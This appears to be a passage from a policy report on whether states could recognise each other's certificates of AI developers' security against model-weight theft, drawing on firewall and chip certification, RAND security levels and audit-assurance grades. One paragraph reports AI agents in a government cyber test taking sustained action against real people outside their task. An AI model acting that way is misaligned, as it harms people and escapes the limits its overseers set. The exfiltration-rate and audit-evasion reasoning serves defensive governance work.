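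Control of cryptography is a weaker explanation. China cared enough about it to have a separate encryption regulator and laboratories, and Russia assigned it to an intelligence service. But Germany, the United States and Canada were all founding members, even though Germany reserves the right to apply its own rules on cryptography and the other two have a separate program for cryptographic modules. A state evidently does not have to give up its own encryption rules to belong.

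The requirement to disclose evaluation reports may have put both states off, but this is conjecture. To issue recognized certificates, they would have had to show confidential reports to visiting foreign certifiers, some perhaps from the NSA's office. The FSB would probably not have agreed to that. However, this would explain only why they did not become issuing members. Consuming members do not receive such visits, and Pakistan's defense ministry was willing to join on those terms.

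Another member's veto is one possible reason that China and Russia are outside the arrangement. Ukraine is now a member, so Russia has practically no chance of admission while the war and its aftermath last. Ukraine's membership does little to explain why Russia did not join before 2014, when relations were better. In China's case, an American official brought up the arrangement in 2008. He suggested talks about its role and did not offer membership, but the US government apparently did not consider the subject closed.

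There is good evidence of mistrust on both sides, but less evidence that it led China and Russia to certify outside the arrangement. American officials suspected that Russian reviewers were looking for flaws to exploit. McDonald attributed China's rules partly to unease about relying on foreign technology to protect its secrets. The 2013 leaks about the NSA and the Dual EC random number generator gave the Chinese and Russian governments better reason for such unease. A Chinese official who recognized an American certificate would give an NSA office's judgment the same weight as that of a Chinese certification body.

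China also had little to gain from joining. Recognition mainly helps manufacturers that want to sell abroad, but Datang could already get a certificate in Norway, and H3C later obtained a European certificate for its network equipment. Joining would have saved Chinese exporters some travel and translation, and perhaps the discomfort of showing their designs to foreign laboratories. In exchange, China would have been expected to accept foreign certificates in a market where it wanted domestic suppliers to grow. No Chinese official is on record as making this calculation, but it fits what the government did.

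The same reasoning probably applies less to Russia, which had fewer exporters of certified hardware. Its source-code reviews show that the government wanted to inspect foreign products itself, especially after 2014. But they don't explain why Russia stayed out of the arrangement in the decade before, when it had already adopted the Common Criteria and FSTEC was reviewing fewer than one Western product a year.

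## What recognition would mean for the security of AI developers

When states began recognizing each other's firewall certificates in 1998, they already had criteria, laboratories and officials who issued the certificates. For the security of AI developers, researchers have so far produced a scale of security levels and a proposal for grading audits. As of early December 2026, no government appears to certify a developer against either, so a state that wanted to recognize such a certificate would first need a partner willing to issue one.

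### Five levels of attacker

The scale comes from RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five Security Levels by the strongest attack that a developer's protection of its model weights should probably withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
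| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | A hundred experienced people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand leading experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The most urgent advice in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is fairly conventional. The report recommends that developers keep every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people access them, guard against insiders, and hire outsiders to attack their defenses. Reaching SL5, the highest of the report's five security levels, would also require isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and new hardware that lets people use a model without exposing its weights.

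In RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scale with five levels for protecting the methods that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, which a thief might want as well as the weights. They found that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of methods could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power. Methods are also harder to protect than weights, because they exist in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and someone can give one away in a conversation.

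A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. An "SL3" certificate therefore needs to specify whether it covers the weights or the methods.

The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged in June 2026 that leading AI companies had roughly reached SL3. It also describes an incident in April in which an unauthorized group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. As far as the article shows, the group did not copy the model's weights. The incident is still a reason for some caution about the SL3 estimate, which outsiders have no good way to check.

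A Security Level also does not specify how to verify that a developer has reached it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework descriptive, meaning that it helps an organization work out what protection against a certain attacker would require. It lists 44 ways someone might obtain a developer's methods and gives an example of suitable defenses for each level. But nobody has published an equivalent, for attacks on AI developers, of the points table for attacks on chips.

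### How much an auditor can know

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, address the missing half of the problem. They want independent auditors to check AI companies' claims about safety and security, with access to confidential information. Theft of models and user data is one of four risks they want audits to cover, along with misuse, unintended behavior and social harms such as addiction. They grade audits by how much confidence the result deserves:

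- AAL-1 is the best that auditors currently do. They depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a minimum for all developers of leading models.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, so they rely less on the company's statements and can examine the company as a whole. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
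- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

A certificate could combine the two scales, although neither RAND nor Brundage and colleagues propose this. The Security Level would describe the attacker the defenses are meant to stop, and the AI Assurance Level would describe how that claim was checked. "SL3 at AAL-1" might mean little more than that the company described good defenses, whereas "SL3 at AAL-2" would mean that auditors had examined the defenses themselves. Even then, the auditors could not rule out that the company had hidden something important from them.

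### What governments check at present

The European Union comes closest to a legal standard. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the buildings and equipment that house them. Under the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a company sets a security goal by naming the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which roughly matches SL3. The company then chooses measures that meet the goal. EU officials supervise compliance, but they do not issue a certificate that Japan or Canada could recognize.

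Britain has more expertise than legal power. It has no legislation on the safety of the most capable AI, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a regulator, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026) by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee lists the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims among ten gaps. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help develop good practice that might later become formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements.

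In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 assessments by May. Companies sometimes supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that officials could see what the underlying model could do.

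These agreements concern the models, not the companies' defenses against theft. An official who learns that a model can help plan a cyberattack has good reason to want its weights protected, but still does not know whether they are. The agreement between the American and British institutes has the same limit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a partnership on research, safety evaluations and guidance. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* mentions joint tests, shared access to models and staff exchanges. British experts also help Anthropic and OpenAI strengthen their models' safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. These safeguards are meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, but a thief with the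 weights could try to remove them.

In September 2026 the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. An audit under the accord could become the basis of a certificate, but only if someone decides what auditors must check and who may overrule them.

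Several groups are working on the missing standard. Three British government bodies are researching secure computing for AI, including how to protect weights, according to the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that NIST write a security standard for AI data centers with the NSA and other agencies. The think tank IFP recommends a prototype in a government facility and guidelines for protecting weights.

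### Which kind of regime could produce a certificate

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and derives four options for AI developers. It covers only the United States, so the last column of the table is an inference from the rules of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement.

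| Option | Who checks | What happens to a company that fails | Could another state recognize the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government standards | Government inspectors, who also try to break in | Penalties or suspension of operations | Yes |
| Authorization to sell to the government | Outside assessors, with approval by a federal program | Loss of authorization | Yes, with care about what the authorization covers |
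| Certification by an industry consortium | Outside auditors, with review by a committee | Loss of the certificate | Only if a government takes responsibility for the consortium |
| Self-regulation with government help | Mostly the company | Nothing formal | No, because there is no verdict to recognize |

RAND rates binding standards highest for security and likely compliance, and says only they offer strong prospects of defending against states. They also place the heaviest burden on companies. An industry consortium would be cheaper and might be easier for companies to accept, but it would probably set lower requirements to attract enough members.

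The United States may be moving toward the consortium. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. If the arrangement's members applied their existing principle, they would refuse such a body's certificates until a government backed it. The American government could do so fairly easily, for example by giving an agency the right to read the audit files and annul a certificate.

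Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar, an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the oversight of financial auditors in the United States. This nonprofit could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. For a foreign state, it would do much of what a certification body does for firewalls, and foreign experts could shadow its work in the same way.

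### One certificate between two allies

Suppose that A and B are close allies. B has agreed to delay training its most powerful models as long as developers in A protect theirs at SL3. If criminals steal and sell a model from A, B will have held back its own companies for nothing. A's certification body has issued the following certificate to A's leading developer:

- Claim: SL3 for model weights, established by an audit at AAL-2.
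- Covered: the newest model, the cluster that trained it and two data centers that run it.
- Not covered: a rented cloud service that also runs the model, and the company's training methods.
- Laboratory: a private firm in A, paid by the developer.
- Validity: one year from 1 March.

The case is invented. The conclusions about it are inferences from what happened with firewalls and chips, except for points credited to a named work.

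B should probably start with what the certificate excludes. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so excellent defenses at two data centers achieve little if a third site holds the same file. The developer chose what the evaluation would cover, much as the Swedish company could leave remote management out of its firewall evaluation. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company by one of its parts, and B could insist that the certificate cover every place where a usable copy exists, including backups, versions adapted for particular customers and copies held by contractors. The two governments could write this requirement into a shared profile, so that no developer could negotiate a smaller scope.

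Next, B needs to know how the laboratory decided that the defenses reach SL3. The most convincing test would be to imitate the attacker. RAND's SL3 attacker is a team of about ten experienced people working for several months. If "several" means four, a full imitation would take about 40 person-months, more than ten times as much as laboratories spend attacking a new chip. A laboratory could save time by starting inside the network, as if an employee had already let it in, but it would then have to explain what it had skipped. At SL5 the attacker has a thousand leading experts working for years, which no laboratory can imitate, so certificates for the top of the scale would have to rest mainly on arguments about why the defenses should hold.

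Another laboratory might also reach a different verdict, so an open-ended attack on a company would not pass the worldwide arrangement's reproducibility test for deeper checks. B and A could agree on exact tests for matters such as who can copy the weights, how quickly former employees lose access and whether the logs are complete, but for the attack exercise B would have to trust the laboratory's skill, as the European smart card group does.

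B would trust the exercise more if its own experts could watch. They might accompany A's certifiers on a site visit, read the laboratory's notes and ask why it abandoned a particular line of attack. In the worldwide arrangement an established member can refuse such an assessment, which would be a poor rule here because B has risked its own AI program on the answer. A would still have reasons to hesitate, since every extra visitor learns something about the defenses and the April incident involved a contractor with legitimate access.

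A government can end access quickly, even for friendly countries, as the United States did in 2026. On 12 June the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports. The government later lifted part of the restriction, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. The order covered the use of models, not security audits, but an assessor from B is also a foreign national and would want to see more sensitive material than a user does. If B depends on its own people being present, the agreement should specify what happens to recognition when A excludes them.

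Some practical work on access has begun. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, sets out a matrix that relates the type of access to the security risks it creates. The summary by RUSI, a British institute, recommends regular reviews and incident reporting for such access. A group convened by RUSI found that people in the field still lack shared definitions (*Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*). Until A and B agree on what "full access" means, B's experts may expect to inspect the servers but receive only a presentation about them.

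Assessors can also cause security problems. In 2026, AI agents in one of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber tests took sustained action against real people, outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident did not involve stolen weights, but it happened at one of the most experienced government testers in the world. B should therefore ask how A's laboratory protects what it learns. A detailed audit report that identifies the weakest entry point and the most careless administrator would be very useful to a thief.

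For that reason the developer will not want to send the full report to B. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary and giving the complete report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Two allies could go a little further and let three or four cleared officials from B read the report in A's offices, without taking a copy home. B's parliament and public would see only the summary and would have to trust those officials, whose government may be keen to preserve the agreement.

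Even an accurate report may soon be out of date. Suppose that on 20 March the developer copies the model to a new data center to keep up with demand. Nobody has audited the building, and the certificate still has more than eleven months to run. A firewall certificate has a similar problem when the maker issues a patch, but the buyer knows about the patch, whereas B might not hear about the new data center.

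Brundage and colleagues write that a finding can become misleading "within days or weeks", and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. In B's case, the certificate could list three or four assumptions, such as the developer's sites and the maximum number of people who can copy the weights. If the developer opened a new site, recognition would stop for the whole company until someone had checked the site, since an attacker needs only one poorly protected copy. Auditors would check things that change slowly, such as staff vetting, once a year, and software would report changes to network settings continuously. The developer would dislike having its status depend on an automatic alarm, and would probably ask for a few days to correct false alarms.

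Finally, B may come to doubt the certificate. Under the worldwide arrangement, the most it could do is stop recognizing the certificates concerned. This is tolerable for firewalls, because a ministry can replace a bad one. But stolen weights cannot be recalled, and the thief may have copied them by the time B has grounds for doubt. B therefore needs remedies early, and could ask for notice of serious incidents within a couple of days, the right to demand a second test by a laboratory of its choice, and an agreed point at which it may resume its own training. Under its present laws, A might not be able to provide even the notice of incidents. In Britain, for example, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found no general duty on AI developers to report them.

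If B's experts had seen the attack exercise, B could reasonably rely on this certificate for the two data centers for a few months. It should not treat the developer as secure at SL3 until the cloud service has also passed.

### Is it worth the trouble among allies?

It would be reasonable to start with allies and a modest level of security. SL3 concerns criminals and insiders, and no friendly government gains from letting them steal a model, so the certifying state and the relying state want the same thing. That was not always true of encryption. Many of the measures are also familiar. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the first two levels for protecting methods as close to ordinary good practice, and expect companies to be able to reach the third within a recognizable corporate structure.

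Some of the groundwork exists. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, compared forms of cooperation between the United States and the EU under four scenarios for how AI develops. Making evaluation, testing and standards compatible was one of only two forms that were worthwhile in all four, and she recommends doing it now. A network of ten institutes, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan, the EU and Kenya, finished its first joint guidance in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This guidance was also about how to evaluate AI systems. But the people who worked on it now know each other, and knowing each other helped the smart card experts a great deal.

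Smaller countries might gain most. Britain's technology minister said in April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, and that Britain would cooperate with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Granados Hernández's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* argues that London is currently the best place for an independent review when an AI system causes alarm. A country with no large AI developer and few specialists could use British findings much as Cyprus uses Swedish firewall certificates.

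The economic argument for recognition is much weaker than it was for firewalls, though. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, and they spend billions of dollars on them. Even if B's own audit of A's leading developer included a thorough attack exercise, it would cost very little by comparison. B should probably do its own audit unless A objects.

Mutual recognition would reduce the number of people who learn the details of an AI developer's security. If ten allies each sent a team, ten teams would know where the developer keeps its weights and how the alarms work. One good audit that all ten states accept creates fewer opportunities for a leak. But all ten would also be relying on any mistakes in that audit, as the buyers of Infineon's chips did. A sensible compromise might be two audits by laboratories with different methods, one chosen by the host state and one by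 its partners.

### Certificates from a rival

Now suppose A and B are rivals, and each suspects the other of stealing technology. B then has more reason to doubt nearly every line of the same certificate.

The most basic problem is that the attackers at SL4 and SL5 are states, and A's certification body belongs to one of them. B may fear that A's intelligence service already has a copy of the weights or could demand one overnight. A certificate that the developer can resist states is not useful evidence against that danger, because the developer would give its own government access. The NSA's part in Dual EC was a smaller example of the same conflict of interest.

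B is also one of the attackers that an SL5 developer has to keep out. To convince B, the developer would have to show it how the defenses work, and B's experts would then know where to look for gaps. Allies can reduce this risk through non-disclosure agreements and trust. If A and B are rivals, A would be helping the intelligence service it built the defenses to stop. An SL3 certificate poses less of a problem, because A can show that it has kept criminals out without explaining how it would deal with B, but B also learns less from it about the threats B fears.

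The other difficulties get worse too:

- B cannot tell whether the list of sites is complete. A could present two tidy data centers and keep a copy of the weights at a military base.
- AAL-2 cannot rule out deception by the company. Here the company and its government might deceive B together, which makes the missing AAL-4 much more important.
- A would have a strong excuse to refuse visits, and B could not distinguish a real security concern from a cover-up.
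- If A stopped reporting changes to the network, B would not know whether the developer had changed nothing or was hiding something.
- B's main remedy would be to leave the agreement. That would hurt A only if A valued B's restraint.

The Chinese chipmaker Datang admitted foreign evaluators because it wanted to sell abroad. The developer of a country's most powerful AI model may also want foreign customers, but its government would probably make the final decision on whether to admit foreign evaluators.

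A US–Chinese certificate would matter only for models whose weights the developers withhold, because nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights. The US would also have to decide whether it wanted them to withhold more models, since publication gives dangerous users access but also lets American researchers study the models.

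Rivals still share some interests, such as keeping terrorist groups from obtaining models that could help them build biological weapons. Granados Hernández relays the suggestion that Western governments might share warnings about such models even with China. The two states could exchange SL3 certificates for that limited purpose and treat them as useful information about each other's precautions, but B should not rely on them alone when making a promise that requires significant sacrifice.

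### Checks that need less trust in a certifier

Researchers working on international AI agreements are trying to give B evidence that it could check for itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could confirm, without seeing each other's secrets, that others follow rules on training and running large models. It describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several of them at once.

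Baker and colleagues write that many of these technologies still have to be built or tested against determined attackers, and that the whole system needs considerable research before states could rely on it with confidence. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need no new hardware, so governments could start with them sooner. These measures would probably work better in countries where employees can contradict the government without being imprisoned.

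Most of this work also addresses a different problem from B's SL3 certificate. A device that shows what a group of chips is doing may reveal a forbidden training run, but not whether an employee could steal the weights. To replace the certificate, B would need measures that both protect the weights and leave evidence an outsider can check.

A limit on outgoing data might be one such measure. Nevo and colleagues recommend physical limits on the bandwidth between the systems that hold weights and the outside world, as a defense against theft. The idea of using them as evidence between states is an inference, and the following numbers are invented. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes), and a data center needs to send its customers four megabytes (4 × 10⁶ bytes) of text per second. A and B jointly install a device on the only outgoing cable that blocks anything faster.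 A thief who took over the entire connection would need

10¹² ÷ (4 × 10⁶) = 250,000 seconds,

or almost three days, and customers would notice immediately that they were getting no answers. A thief who hid the theft in 1% of the traffic would need 100 times as long, about 290 days. B's experts could check the device and its seals without learning what passed through the cable or how the rest of the security worked.

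A smaller or compressed model could be sent out faster. The device also would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, and B would still have to confirm that there was no second cable. So A would have to let inspectors walk around the outside of the building and perhaps watch the exits, but they would not need to see the company's network. Many governments have accepted roughly this kind of inspection under arms control treaties. The hardest remaining problem is a copy that A never declared, which no device at the declared site can detect.

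Developing these tools may itself be a realistic form of cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint research would improve dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable subjects for such research. Both sides need to trust the monitoring device, so both have reason to help design it, and neither has to share a valuable model to do so.

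IFP similarly recommends that the US government use talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. It also suggests that countries with national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity for verification. Allies could test a bandwidth monitor on each other first, since a mistake between them would be embarrassing but not dangerous. They would also learn how often it raises false alarms, which A and B should know before they make delaying a training run depend on it.
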